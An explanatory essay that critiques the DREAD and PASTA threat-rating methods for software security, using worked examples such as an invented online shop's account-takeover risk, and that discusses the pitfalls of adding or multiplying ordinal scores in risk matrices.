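Base severity plus boost gives a number from 1 to 9, and each number is a bucket that sets whether and when to release a fix. Bucket 1 is "won't fix", bucket 3 is the next release, bucket 5 is a service pack (a bundle of fixes between releases) and bucket 9 is a high-priority bulletin (an urgent public notice with a fix). The even-numbered buckets mean the team should consider the next step up, so bucket 6 is "consider bulletin" and bucket 8 is "consider high priority". Bucket 7 falls between those two, so it is presumably an ordinary bulletin.

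The two threats from the 2003 guide come out like this:

| Threat | Damage | f | Base severity | Boost | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted credentials | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Meier and colleagues rated both threats high. LeBlanc's method separates them by two buckets, which helps a team that can't fix everything at once. It also spreads out threats in general. Of the 243 possible sets of answers, 171 fall into the 2003 guide's medium band, while LeBlanc's fullest bucket, number 5, holds 48.

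The separation depends entirely on exploitability, however. SQL injection also scores higher for affected users, but that makes no difference because f adds 2 in both cases. The boost is sensitive to the discoverability rating. Rating the credentials threat high instead of medium moves it from bucket 6 to bucket 8, where it ties with SQL injection. Rating it low moves it down to bucket 5, and its fix waits for a service pack.

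The repair also does little to resolve the disagreement between Doug and Tina. Converted to three levels, Doug's scores are medium for damage, high for reliability and low for the rest, which puts the flaw in bucket 3. Tina's scores put it in bucket 9. Having fewer levels prevents arguments over whether a score should be 6 or 7, but Doug and Tina's disagreements are much larger.

### The repair and LeBlanc's own example

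LeBlanc rejected the average because it could not tell a nuisance from a catastrophe, so his new method ought to be able to. He didn't work the pair through in his post, but the conversion is easy, with 10 becoming high and 1 becoming low:

| Flaw | Damage | f | Base severity | Boost | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known nuisance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Hidden catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

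The two flaws have different base severities, 3 and 5, but the boost cancels the difference and puts both in bucket 7. The pop-up nuisance also lands one bucket above the intercepted credentials, so a team that followed the buckets would deal with the pop-ups first.

If both flaws have medium exploitability, the nuisance ranks above the catastrophe. The catastrophe gets no boost and stays in bucket 5, while the nuisance gets a boost of 3 and reaches bucket 6. The 2003 guide's simple sum would at least have tied them at 12 points each.

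The cause is the size of the boost. Going from low to high damage adds two points to the base severity. Going from low to high discoverability adds two points to the boost if exploitability is low or high, and three if it is medium. LeBlanc wanted damage to weigh heavily, and it does in the base severity, but the boost gives discoverability at least as much influence on the final bucket. Halving the boost would separate his nuisance, at 5, from his catastrophe, at 6, although he would then have had to change the deadlines.

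The buckets are deadlines, and two flaws can be equally urgent for different reasons. People may already be exploiting the nuisance, while nobody may have found the catastrophe. But LeBlanc does not seem to have intended this tie. He said that a well-known and easily exploited nuisance should still be fixed in a service pack, which is bucket 5. A nuisance stays in that bucket only if it is also unreliable or affects few people. His pop-ups work every time on everyone, so they go two buckets higher. LeBlanc had checked all 45 combinations of severity and boost in a spreadsheet and said he had to "really work" to find results that made no sense, but he seems not to have tried the pop-up example he had started with.

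A team could still use the system sensibly by recording the base severity next to the bucket. The nuisance would then score 3 and 7 and the catastrophe 5 and 7, so anyone could see which was more serious. LeBlanc wrote that Microsoft was not using the system very much and that its response centre worked differently, and he warned readers not to apply this or any other system without thinking.

### Whether the factors are independent

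LeBlanc's main argument for keeping the five factors was that they are independent, because none implies or is highly correlated with another. If they were not independent, a team that added them up would count the same fact twice. He did not claim this for STRIDE, where elevation of privilege can lead to threats in all the other categories.

Even if one DREAD score "does not imply" another, the two may not be "independent". A person's height doesn't imply their weight, but taller people tend to be heavier. LeBlanc gave no data on whether DREAD scores are correlated, and the published definitions give some reason to expect that they are.

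In the 2003 guide's table, how widely a feature is used affects two of the ratings. A flaw in an "obscure feature" scores 1 for affected users, and a flaw in a seldom-used part of the product scores 2 for discoverability. A noticeable flaw in the most commonly used feature would probably score 3 for both. The difference in usage therefore changes the total by three points, on a scale that only runs from 5 to 15.

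Publication has a similar effect. When somebody posts working instructions for an attack, discoverability becomes high by definition, and exploitability is likely to rise because a novice can now follow the instructions. LeBlanc's boost combined these two factors, so a single post on a mailing list could move a flaw from no boost to the full four points.

Microsoft's driver guide mixes the factors further. It rates threats to features "installed by default" as highly reproducible, although the 2003 guide counts the default configuration under affected users. It also defines discoverability as the likelihood that someone will exploit the threat, which is closer to the overall likelihood of an attack than to how easy the flaw is to find.

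The same thing happens when people fill in the scores. One of the flaws that OpenStack used to test its version of DREAD let users read passwords in a settings file if they had the authority to create a certain kind of entry. The scorer used this condition for two scores, giving reproducibility a 7 because the attack is easy for anyone with that authority and exploitability a 5 because few users have it.

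LeBlanc's definitions avoid some of this, because his reliability score ignores the preconditions for an attack. A team that kept to that rule could probably score reliability and exploitability separately, but discoverability would still overlap with both exploitability and affected users. Making the factors fully independent would not have fixed the average either, since the tie between the nuisance and the catastrophe comes from equal weights.

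### Does scoring discoverability reward secrecy?

A low discoverability score lowers a flaw's priority because few people know about it. On the original scale, a secret flaw rates 1.8 points out of 10 lower than an otherwise identical public one, and a team can get some of that reduction without repairing anything. Doug gave his flaw a 1 because no user page linked to the administration page. If a link had existed, the team could have lowered the score by deleting it, but an attacker who guessed the address would still have got in.

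The people who score discoverability are also badly placed to judge it. Shostack noticed that people tend to underestimate how easily others could find the flaws in their own product. The problem is worse during design, because no outsider has seen the product and every threat can look obscure. Fixing the score at 10 avoids the guess, and OpenStack does this even when the finder reported the flaw privately.

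Cogley argued that the advice to give every threat a 10 for discoverability shows that DREAD is too detailed and not a meaningful measurement, because the answer never changes. This is a fair criticism of that factor but a weaker one of DREAD as a whole, since a team can drop discoverability and keep the other four factors.

There is still a case for asking about discoverability, because a flaw that attackers already know about needs attention today, while one that nobody has found might safely wait for a proper repair. LeBlanc's advice was to take no comfort from low discoverability but "to get really alarmed if it is high".

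LeBlanc intended his boost to work that way, as it adds points for a public flaw and never subtracts any for a hidden one. But in a ranking, a flaw that misses the boost falls behind those that get it, which has the same effect as a penalty. A flaw with the maximum base severity and medium exploitability goes in bucket 8 if it is easy to discover and bucket 5 if it is hard, which is the difference between a possible high-priority bulletin and a service pack. Being hard to discover can therefore still delay a fix, although LeBlanc limited this by ensuring that a flaw with a base severity of 5 never drops below a service pack.

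It is probably best to leave discoverability out while a product is in design and, after release, to ask only whether anyone outside has published the flaw or started exploiting it. A team can check this, and although the answer can change overnight, it affects how soon to act and not the severity. Holding discoverability at high for every threat also lets LeBlanc's method pass his own test, with the nuisance in bucket 7 and the catastrophe in bucket 9. However, the lowest possible bucket then becomes 3, so a team would have to give up "won't fix" or move the deadlines.

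### What the scores leave out

LeBlanc also defended DREAD more broadly, arguing that people expected too much of the number. He said that STRIDE had faults as a classification but helped people focus a debate about what to do, and he thought many useful things would fail a strict academic test. One reader of his blog suggested using DREAD to compare flaws with one another, by reviewing all the code in an area before scoring the whole list, then ranking any new flaw against those already on it. This would help with consistency, since it is easier to say that one flaw is worse than another than to say that it deserves a 7, but it would not help two teams with separate lists.

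Another reader complained that DREAD and STRIDE were little use for talking to a manager, who wants to hear about risk. LeBlanc agreed. In a second post on his Microsoft blog that August, he wrote that the two methods exist "to facilitate a technical discussion", and that managers need the results of that discussion and not a score that takes an hour to explain. He then set out what risk would require:

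Risk = f(vulnerability, threat, value) − risk of fix

He used "threat" to mean an active attacker who can exploit the vulnerability, and "value" to mean what the attacker would gain. He called DREAD a reasonable start on assessing the vulnerability but said it did not cover threat or value at all. He suggested explaining the result in a paragraph rather than giving it a score.

This is a much smaller claim than the one in the 2003 guide, where Meier and colleagues offered DREAD as a way to calculate risk and labelled the total a "risk rating". It may even be slightly too modest, because damage and affected users cover part of the harm an attack would do. But they describe that harm in general terms, such as an attacker gaining administrator powers, and the loss to a particular owner can be very different. LeBlanc's analogy was a thief who cuts open the roof of a convertible and wrecks the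 dashboard to steal the stereo, gaining $50 while the owner pays $2,500. Similarly, someone who defaces a company's website gains very little but may considerably damage the company's name.

The last term is close to what CERT/CC calls "change risk". LeBlanc thought a company that sells software to many customers could not judge the attackers or the value very well, because both vary by customer. A team that builds software for a single organisation has that information, and he said the team had to take it into account.

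## How PASTA works, from business goals to ranked risks

LeBlanc admitted that DREAD left out who might attack a system and what they would gain. Teams using PASTA study both and estimate what a successful attack would cost the business. Tony UcedaVélez, who runs the security consultancy VerSprite, and Marco Morana published the method in their 2015 book *Risk Centric Threat Modeling*. UcedaVélez (2012) had already presented its seven stages in a conference talk, *Real World Threat Modeling Using the PASTA Methodology*.

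UcedaVélez explains in *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies* that a theoretical threat may not be a material risk. It becomes one if the system supports something the organisation values, a credible attacker wants it, and a usable weakness lets that attacker cause real harm. PASTA's stages check these conditions roughly in that order.

The example here is an imaginary online shop that lets customers save their card details. The threat is account takeover, in which criminals log in as customers and order goods with the saved cards. All figures given for the shop are invented.

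### Who does the work

*Risk Centric Application Threat Modeling Case Studies* (UcedaVélez, 2017) divides the work among fifteen roles and estimates how long each stage takes. The table shows who is responsible for most of the work at each stage.

| Stage | Mainly responsible | Passes on | First model | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Project manager, business analyst, compliance staff, technology chief's office | Business goals, cost of a failure, risk profile | 2–4 hours | Under 1 hour |
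| 2. Technical scope | Software engineers | List of components and users | 3–4 hours | 1–3 hours |
| 3. Decomposition | Software engineers | Data flow diagram, use cases, trust boundaries | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 4. Threat analysis | Business analyst, engineers, quality testers | Likely threats and attackers | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 5. Weakness and vulnerability analysis | Engineers, vulnerability assessor, penetration tester | Weaknesses matched to threats | 12 hours | 6 hours |
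| 6. Attack modelling | Engineers, quality testers, penetration tester | Attack trees, record of which attacks worked | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 7. Risk and impact analysis | Engineers, penetration tester | Ranked risks and countermeasures | 5 days | 5 days |

A penetration tester is someone the company pays to attack its own system. The architect is accountable for every stage. In UcedaVélez's chart, the company's IT risk leader is only kept informed about stage 7, which is odd for a method built around business risk.

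The first six stages add up to 41 to 44 hours for a new model. The five days for stage 7 include developing the countermeasures. UcedaVélez doesn't specify whether the hours are for the whole team or each person, which makes a big difference because so many roles are involved.

### Stages 1 and 2: objectives and technical scope

The team starts with the business requirements, the company's security rules, its legal obligations and any earlier assessments. It uses these to write down what the application is for and what a failure would cost. UcedaVélez's 2012 example is an online bank with three million registered customers. Its profile also lists the types of user, how sensitive the data is and whether the application handles high-risk transactions.

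The shop's goal is to let returning customers buy in a few clicks, so it saves their cards, and the sales manager will resist anything that slows login. The shop also has to meet the card industry's security standard and data protection law. The finance team estimates that a successful takeover campaign would reach about 5,000 accounts and cost $100 per account, mostly in refunds and bank charges, a total of $500,000.

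Every later dollar figure depends on this estimate. If the true loss were $50,000, the final risk would be ten times smaller, however carefully the team had analysed the attack. VerSprite's *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling* concedes that it takes skill to get a specific answer to "what would this actually cost us" from a busy manager who is annoyed to be in a security meeting. If the answer is vague, the team can still complete all seven stages, but the resulting model won't be based on business risk.

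In stage 2, engineers list the technology that supports those goals. The shop has a website, a mobile app, a customer database, an outside payment provider, an e-mail service and a tool that support staff use to edit accounts. The team can check each component against standard security settings without identifying a particular threat, which UcedaVélez calls a "blind threat model". The list also determines what the diagram in stage 3 covers.

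### Stages 3 and 4: decomposition and threat analysis

Stage 3 produces much the same data flow diagram that Microsoft's teams draw. The engineers trace which components each use case involves, such as logging in, resetting a password or paying with a saved card. They also mark the trust boundaries. In the shop, one boundary separates the public internet from the web server, and another separates the support tool from the customer database.

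Teams usually draw on existing documents for this, but VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* warns that outdated documents limit the quality of the stage. If the shop's old diagram omitted the support tool, for example, the team would not consider attacks through it, and the final ranking would omit them too.

In stage 4, the team works out who is likely to attack and how, using reports of attacks on similar companies, the company's own logs and records of past incidents. UcedaVélez makes the business analyst responsible for collecting this intelligence, with the security operations staff as advisers. VerSprite says the main outside source is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Engineers can also use STRIDE to look for threats in this stage.

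The shop's logs contain thousands of failed logins, most of them single attempts on different accounts. This suggests that criminals are testing e-mail addresses and passwords leaked from other websites. Their motive is money, and goods bought with saved cards are easy to resell. Account takeover therefore goes on the list of likely threats and becomes the top of an attack tree.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's course text *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) points out a weakness in this approach. Known attacks are a good guide to what has worked elsewhere, but not to new threats that arise from a system's own design. A team can look for those too, but PASTA emphasises threats already seen in the real world.

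A software developer who reviewed the 2015 book on his personal site, in *Book Reviews*, would reverse the order, finding weaknesses first and then using knowledge of the attackers to decide which to fix. He compares software to a fortress and thinks it is fragile to look for weaknesses to an air attack only if the enemy is known to have aircraft.

The shop's logs point to stolen passwords but contain nothing about the support tool, because nobody has attacked it yet. An engineer who applied STRIDE to the diagram would ask who could impersonate a support agent, and would probably find the threat that way. STRIDE is therefore more than an optional extra in stage 4 for a team with little history of attacks.

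### Stage 5: weaknesses and vulnerabilities

The team then looks for weaknesses that would make the listed threats possible. It scans the system, reviews the design and code, and reads earlier vulnerability reports, then attaches each relevant weakness to a branch of the attack tree. A weakness that makes no credible threat possible gets lower priority, even if a scanner rates it as severe.

The shop's team finds two weaknesses that could let criminals take over accounts. The login page locks an account after five wrong passwords, but this doesn't stop criminals who try one leaked password on each of thousands of accounts. Support agents can also change any customer's e-mail address without a colleague's approval, so a criminal who stole one agent's login could redirect password resets for any number of customers.

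The second of these counts as a vulnerability under only one of the two definitions UcedaVélez has given in his talks. In 2012 he defined a vulnerability as a weakness in any aspect of a system, including operational practices. By 2017 he had narrowed it to an imperfection in software or firmware code. The older definition is better here because the support tool works exactly as its programmers intended.

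### Stage 6: attack modelling and simulation

The attacker has to complete every step that an attack tree joins by AND, but only one of the branches that it joins by OR. The shop's tree has two branches, either of which leads to account takeover within a year:

- **Password path:** criminals obtain enough working passwords (0.4) AND their orders go through before the shop notices (0.5).
- **Support path:** criminals steal a support agent's login and use it to take over customers' accounts (0.1).

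For an AND, the team multiplies the probabilities:

Password path = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

For an OR, it is easiest to start with the chance that every path fails. The password path fails with probability 0.8 and the support path with probability 0.9, so both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

Yearly likelihood = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

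Adding 0.2 and 0.1 would give 0.3, which is slightly too high because it counts the years in which both paths succeed twice.

The attack simulation in PASTA's name happens at this stage. A penetration tester tries the attacks shown in the tree and records what worked and why, and the team revises the tree and the threat analysis to match. At the shop, the tester might log in to test accounts with known passwords and try to place a burst of orders. If the orders get through in five trials out of ten, the team has some basis for the 0.5.

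It is a weak basis, though. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The trials also measure only how often an attack works once somebody attempts it, not how often criminals will attempt it in a year. The 0.4 has to come from the shop's own history, reports from similar shops or someone's judgement. *Book Reviews*, written by a developer, questions how anyone could sensibly assign the book's "probability of success".

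### Stage 7: risk and impact analysis

In the last stage, the team combines the likelihood from the tree with the loss from stage 1:

Expected yearly loss = 0.28 × $500,000 = $140,000

This is the usual way to estimate a threat's yearly cost. *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*, a textbook chapter, calls the result the annualised loss expectancy, defined as the loss from one event times the number of events per year. It also warns against using the method for unprecedented attacks. The shop's calculation assumes no more than one loss a year. If both paths could succeed in the same year and cause separate losses of $500,000 each, the expected loss would be $150,000.

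The team then considers countermeasures. Suppose the shop asks customers for a second login factor, a one-time code sent to their phones. Criminals on the password path now need the code as well, which adds another AND step. If that step has a probability of 0.1, the path's probability falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. The support path stays at 0.1 because an agent can also change the phone number.

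New likelihood = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.118

New expected loss = 0.118 × $500,000 = $59,000

The probability of an attacker getting past a one-time password shouldn't be zero. In UcedaVélez's 2012 banking example, a fraudster captures the password as the customer types it and logs in as the customer.

The second factor reduces the expected loss by $81,000 a year. It is worth having if it costs less than that, including the profit lost when customers give up at the extra step, which was the sales manager's objection in stage 1. If the code costs $30,000 a year to run and loses the shop $60,000 of profit, the total is $90,000, and the shop would be better off with a different measure, perhaps asking for a code only when an order goes to a new address.

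The team can also use the figures to rank threats. Suppose the shop has a 0.3 chance each year of an attack that takes its website offline during a sale, at a cost of $300,000. The expected loss is $90,000 a year, so this threat ranks below account takeover before the shop adds the second factor and above it afterwards. Almost all the remaining risk of account takeover comes from the support path, so the team should next require a colleague to approve changes to customers' e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

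The expected loss still doesn't distinguish a steady cost from a rare disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. A shop with only $200,000 in the bank should care more about the original tree's 28% chance of losing $500,000 than about the $140,000 average.

### Are the steps really independent?

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 assumes that criminals who have working passwords are no better than anyone else at getting orders past the shop's checks. This is unlikely, because a well-organised gang will be good at both.

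Suppose a gang like this targets the shop in half of all years. When it does, it has an 80% chance of obtaining enough passwords and always gets its orders through. In the other years, nobody manages either step. The average probabilities of the two steps are still 0.4 and 0.5, as on the tree, but the password path now succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, twice the earlier figure. If the support path is unaffected, the yearly likelihood rises from 0.28 to 0.46 and the expected loss from $140,000 to $230,000.

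To avoid this error, the team should estimate the probability of each step assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones. For the second step, the team would estimate how often orders go through when the people placing them have thousands of working passwords. Multiplying these probabilities is correct whether or not the steps are independent.

The OR calculation is less sensitive in this case to how the paths are related. The likelihood would be 0.2 if the support path succeeded only in years when the password path did too, and 0.3 if the two never succeeded in the same year. The expected loss is therefore at least $100,000 and at most $150,000.

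Attackers also respond to countermeasures, which is a harder problem. Criminals who can no longer use stolen passwords may put more effort into deceiving support staff. If this raises the likelihood of the support path from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall likelihood with the second factor is 1 − 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.216, and the expected loss is $108,000. The second factor then saves only $32,000 a year, not $81,000. A team that treats the likelihood of the support path as fixed will tend to overvalue the countermeasure it is considering.

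### The residual-risk formula

UcedaVélez's talks include a formula for residual risk, which is the risk that remains after countermeasures. In 2012 he printed it like this:

Rrisk =[(tp * vp)/c] * i

The 2017 slides repeat it and give a version in words, in which "Vuln(p1) * Attack(p2) * Impact" is divided by "Countermeasures". So *tp* is the probability of the threat or attack, *vp* the probability of the vulnerability, *c* the countermeasures and *i* the impact. VerSprite's *What is the PASTA Threat Model?* adds an exposure factor, *E*:

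Rr = Tp x Vp x I / C x E

VerSprite measures *Tp* and *Vp* from 0 to 1, and a *Tp* of 1 means the attack is certain. These look like probabilities. If the shop used 0.4 and 0.5 with an impact of $500,000, the numerator would be $100,000, the expected loss from the password path alone.

VerSprite's method of setting the numbers is closer to scoring. It recommends a higher *Tp* when the company's logs contain more events that match the threat. Ten thousand failed logins suggest that somebody is trying to break in, but they don't show whether the yearly probability is 0.4 or 0.7. Better logging at the shop would record more events and raise *Tp* even if the criminals did nothing new. VerSprite also describes *Vp* in one place as the chance that an attacker discovers the vulnerability and in another as the chance that they exploit it.

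UcedaVélez's slides include a simpler option for teams with little data, who can place each probability in one of four bands: below 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and above 75%. The bands better reflect what the team knows, but multiplying them produces a wide range. If the shop puts its two steps in the 25–50% and 50–75% bands, the password path's probability could be from 0.125 to 0.375, and its expected loss from $62,500 to $187,500.

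The countermeasure term is the biggest problem. VerSprite measures *C* from 0, for no effect, to 1, for complete mitigation, and then divides by it. The table applies this to the password path, leaving out *E*, and compares it with multiplying by the share of the risk that remains, 1 − *C*:

| Effectiveness of countermeasures (*C*) | $100,000 divided by *C* | $100,000 times (1 − *C*) |
|---|---|---|
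| 0 (none) | Undefined | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.9 (the second login factor) | $111,111 | $10,000 |
| 1 (complete) | $100,000 | $0 |

Dividing by *C* leaves the shop with the full $100,000 of risk even when a countermeasure is perfect, and it makes a half-effective one appear to double the risk. The results therefore can't be dollars of residual risk and can't be meaningfully compared with the price of a countermeasure. A team that only wanted a ranking might not notice the error, because better countermeasures still give lower numbers.

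The formula works if *c* is instead the number by which the countermeasures divide the risk. The second login factor makes the password path ten times less likely, so *c* is 10 and the formula gives the correct residual risk of $10,000. UcedaVélez's original version could be read this way because he gave no scale for *c* in either talk, but VerSprite's version defines a scale that rules this reading out.

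*E* has a similar fault. VerSprite defines it as the extent to which attacks can affect the system, including how visible and accessible the system is. In explaining the formula, VerSprite tells readers to divide by *E*, which would give a more exposed system a lower risk. In the 2017 slides, UcedaVélez instead multiplied an exposure factor by the value of the asset to get the loss from one event. Applying the usual order of operations to the printed formula also means multiplying by *E*, so the mistake may be in the explanation.

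VerSprite's *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling* also makes the stage 7 formula seem less important. It calls weighing an attack's likelihood against its cost "a judgment call, not a formula" and says that other frameworks can't remove the judgement either. That is a better account of the method. The attack tree with yearly probabilities serves the same purpose as the formula, but it also lets a colleague see which branch a number belongs to and argue about it.

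### GitLab's shorter version

GitLab, which makes a software development platform, describes its version of PASTA in its public handbook. Its security team also considered STRIDE, attack trees, card games and "evil personas", which are profiles of imaginary attackers. The team found most of the alternatives too focused on code or attacks, and worried that card games would not work well for a company that meets on Zoom. It chose PASTA because the method could "scale up or scale down" and could take in reports from the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

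GitLab's handbook says that a full PASTA model is usually unnecessary and that in many cases a team needs only stages 4, 5 and 6, with STRIDE to help define the threats. But engineers who request a threat model must supply the use case, entry points, trust levels and a data flow diagram, so they still do much of stage 3 before the security team starts.

GitLab also uses three tiers from UcedaVélez's slides. The lightest, the blind model, covers stages 1 and 2 and checks components against the company's standards. The middle tier adds evidence from logs and threat reports, and GitLab assigns it stages 3 to 5. The fullest tier uses all seven stages and tests the threats against real data.

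GitLab's handbook also suggests using PASTA for events that can hardly be called attacks, such as the sale of the company's product to a controversial organisation or bad publicity from an executive's social media post. Used this way, PASTA has become a general method of planning for trouble.

A team that keeps only stages 4 to 6 of PASTA gets a list of plausible attacks but no business ranking, because stage 1 supplies the cost of a failure and stage 7 uses it to rank the risks. GitLab partly makes up for this by ranking threats in stage 5 and including a summary of impact in stage 6. At the shop, a team using only these three stages could learn that both paths to account takeover are feasible, but not whether an $80,000 countermeasure is worth buying.

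### Weight, expertise and salesmanship

Most outside descriptions of PASTA mention how much work it takes. Shevchenko and colleagues call it "laborious" but praise its documentation. *Evaluating Threat Modeling Methodologies* (2023), from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says PASTA gives a more realistic analysis than STRIDE or DREAD but takes longer and demands a high level of expertise. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, calls it "heavyweight, expertise-intensive", though he was introducing his own method.

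UcedaVélez's own estimates support them. Assuming eight-hour days, a first model takes at least 81 hours. At that rate, a company with 100 applications would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, even if the estimates cover the whole team.

The method also needs data that many companies don't have, such as logs that go back far enough and records of past losses. A company without them can still fill in every branch of an attack tree, and the result will look the same as a tree built on evidence. Expertise only partly solves this problem. VerSprite accepts that ten analysts applying PASTA to a hundred systems would differ somewhat on what counts as a high, medium or low impact. It recommends shared scoring criteria. Sullivan's imaginary colleagues Doug and Tina could also have used such criteria.

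Sources differ on when to use PASTA. CMS says teams typically apply it late, when a system is close to deployment, while VerSprite wants them to model threats while they can still change the architecture. Each timing suits different stages of the method. A team can set objectives, draw the system and identify attackers during design, but it can't run a penetration test on a login page until the page has been built. A team that starts early has to guess many of the probabilities and revisit them later.

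Much of the writing in favour of PASTA comes from VerSprite, a company that sells it. VerSprite advertises a threat modelling service based on "the Methodology We Created", and UcedaVélez's comparison of PASTA with its rivals ends by promoting Fork, the company's software for applying it. Even Shevchenko and colleagues' independent survey relies heavily on UcedaVélez's slides and book for its account of the method. The book's chapter *Intro to PASTA* openly lists "a marketable message around risk mitigation strategy" among the things the method provides.

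Because VerSprite has a commercial interest in PASTA, general claims about the method's success need support from other sources. That interest doesn't make the method wrong, and VerSprite has been franker about PASTA's weaknesses than many of the people who recommend it.

When people complain that PASTA takes too much work, the usual reply is that a team can do less of it. UcedaVélez's three tiers are one way to do that, and he says that Fork can create a first model in under two hours. The CloudPets case in his 2017 talk is a good argument for the lightest tier, although he used it to illustrate the full method. CloudPets were stuffed animals that let parents and children exchange voice messages over the internet. Criminals got the children's recordings from a database that anyone could reach from the web without properly logging in, and then tried to extort money. Checking the database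 against standard security settings in stage 2 should have caught the problem, without an attack tree.

The reply is only partly convincing. VerSprite admits that it has no data comparing the results of full and light versions, and that PASTA's documentation doesn't specify a minimum version. A company can therefore do almost any amount of work and call it PASTA. Companies also tend to save work by cutting the parts that distinguish the method, as GitLab did. A small team would probably do better to shrink every stage than to drop some completely. The shop could spend an hour agreeing on the cost of an account takeover, draw a tree for its two or three worst threats and use rough bands for the probabilities. It could still compare the result with the price of a countermeasure.

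### The missing evaluation

No independent study appears to compare PASTA with another method. Two papers that review experiments on threat modelling, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) and *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), describe tests of STRIDE, attack trees and misuse cases but none of PASTA. Wolf, Simopoulos and colleagues (2021) adapted PASTA to internet-connected devices and built a prototype to show that their approach was feasible. Their work is useful to someone who wants to try the same thing, but it doesn't show that PASTA finds more threats or ranks them better than a method that takes less work.

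The closest relevant evidence is for a different technique, eSTRIDE, a version of STRIDE that concentrates on the most critical parts of a system. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* reports two industrial case studies in which participants found threats at the same rate with eSTRIDE as with ordinary STRIDE, but twice as many of them were high priority. This partly supports PASTA's idea of deciding what matters before looking for threats. But eSTRIDE has neither PASTA's seven stages nor its residual-risk formula, and the result suggests that a team may be able to get much of the benefit by adding a short discussion of priorities to its existing method.

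## What goes wrong when ratings are added or multiplied

A team using PASTA multiplies probabilities by dollar amounts, and the ratios between such values are meaningful. A probability of 0.2 is twice one of 0.1, and $500,000 is five times $100,000. But a DREAD score of 3 for damage is only a label for "high", and the designers could have chosen 5 instead. If a team adds or multiplies such labels, the ranking may depend as much on the numbers chosen as on the threats.

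### Numbers that only give an order

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types. On a nominal scale, the numbers are just names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, ranks things without fixing the distance between steps. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero, so 20°C is ten degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal steps and a true zero. Under Stevens's rules, an analyst may take the median of ordinal scores but not the mean, because the mean relies on equal steps.

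Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale. Suppose a team rates two threats to a shop for impact and likelihood. Theft of the customer database has high impact and low likelihood, while defacement of the home page is medium on both. The table shows the sum of each threat's impact and likelihood ratings under three sets of numeric labels.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Database theft | Defaced home page | Ranks first |
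|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Database theft |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Defaced home page |

All three sets keep low below medium and medium below high, so the ratings give no reason to prefer one set. A team that uses 1, 2, 3 has decided, usually without discussion, that going from low to medium matters as much as going from medium to high. Mozilla's draft uses scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5, which are not evenly spaced.

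If one threat scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, it gets the larger total under any labels. This is why SQL injection ranked above intercepted credentials in every version of DREAD.

With five factors and three levels each, only about a quarter of all possible pairs of different sets of ratings have a winner in this sense. For the rest, a team could put either threat first by widening the gaps between the numbers given to a single factor's levels.

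### Multiplying the scores

Howard's original formula multiplies two scores, as do Koch and colleagues. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", yet the calculation looks reasonable once somebody replaces them with 3 and 1. If the lowest label is 0, any product that includes it is 0, however high the other score is.

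*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) uses an example from the oil industry. A trade article had rated three things that could go wrong while drilling a well, using bands numbered from 1 to 6 for probability and for cost. The losses in the table are the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues used, with an assumed range of $20 million to $80 million for a blowout.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Product, 6 = worst | Product, 1 = worst |
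|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

When 6 is the worst score, the products rank the outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses. Reversing the numbering of the bands, so that the smallest product is the most urgent, moves the blowout from last place to first. Of the 30 oil and gas papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five gave the worst outcomes the lowest scores and the others gave them the highest.

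DREAD avoids this fault because it adds its ratings. Reversing the labels in a sum only reverses the ranking, which somebody would probably notice. *Computational Analysis of Scoring Models for R and D Project Selection*, an early study of scores for choosing research projects, also found important advantages in adding over multiplying. But it found that the results were highly sensitive to how the builders set up the model, whether it added or multiplied.

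The width of the bands also affects the ranking. Thomas and colleagues varied the widths of the probability and cost bands, with the bands numbered upward and then downward, and the ranking changed in three of the four arrangements. They also measured how badly the scores misrepresent the amounts. Moving from cost band 3 to band 4 raises the score by a third, but it raises the midpoint of the band by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million.

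### Risk matrices and range compression

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and red for risks to act on. A team may set the colours by multiplying scores or by choosing them directly, but the problems with bands arise either way.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called one of these problems range compression, meaning that a matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks. In the drilling example, the top cost band covers everything above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout, would get the same rating of 6 as a loss of $21 million.

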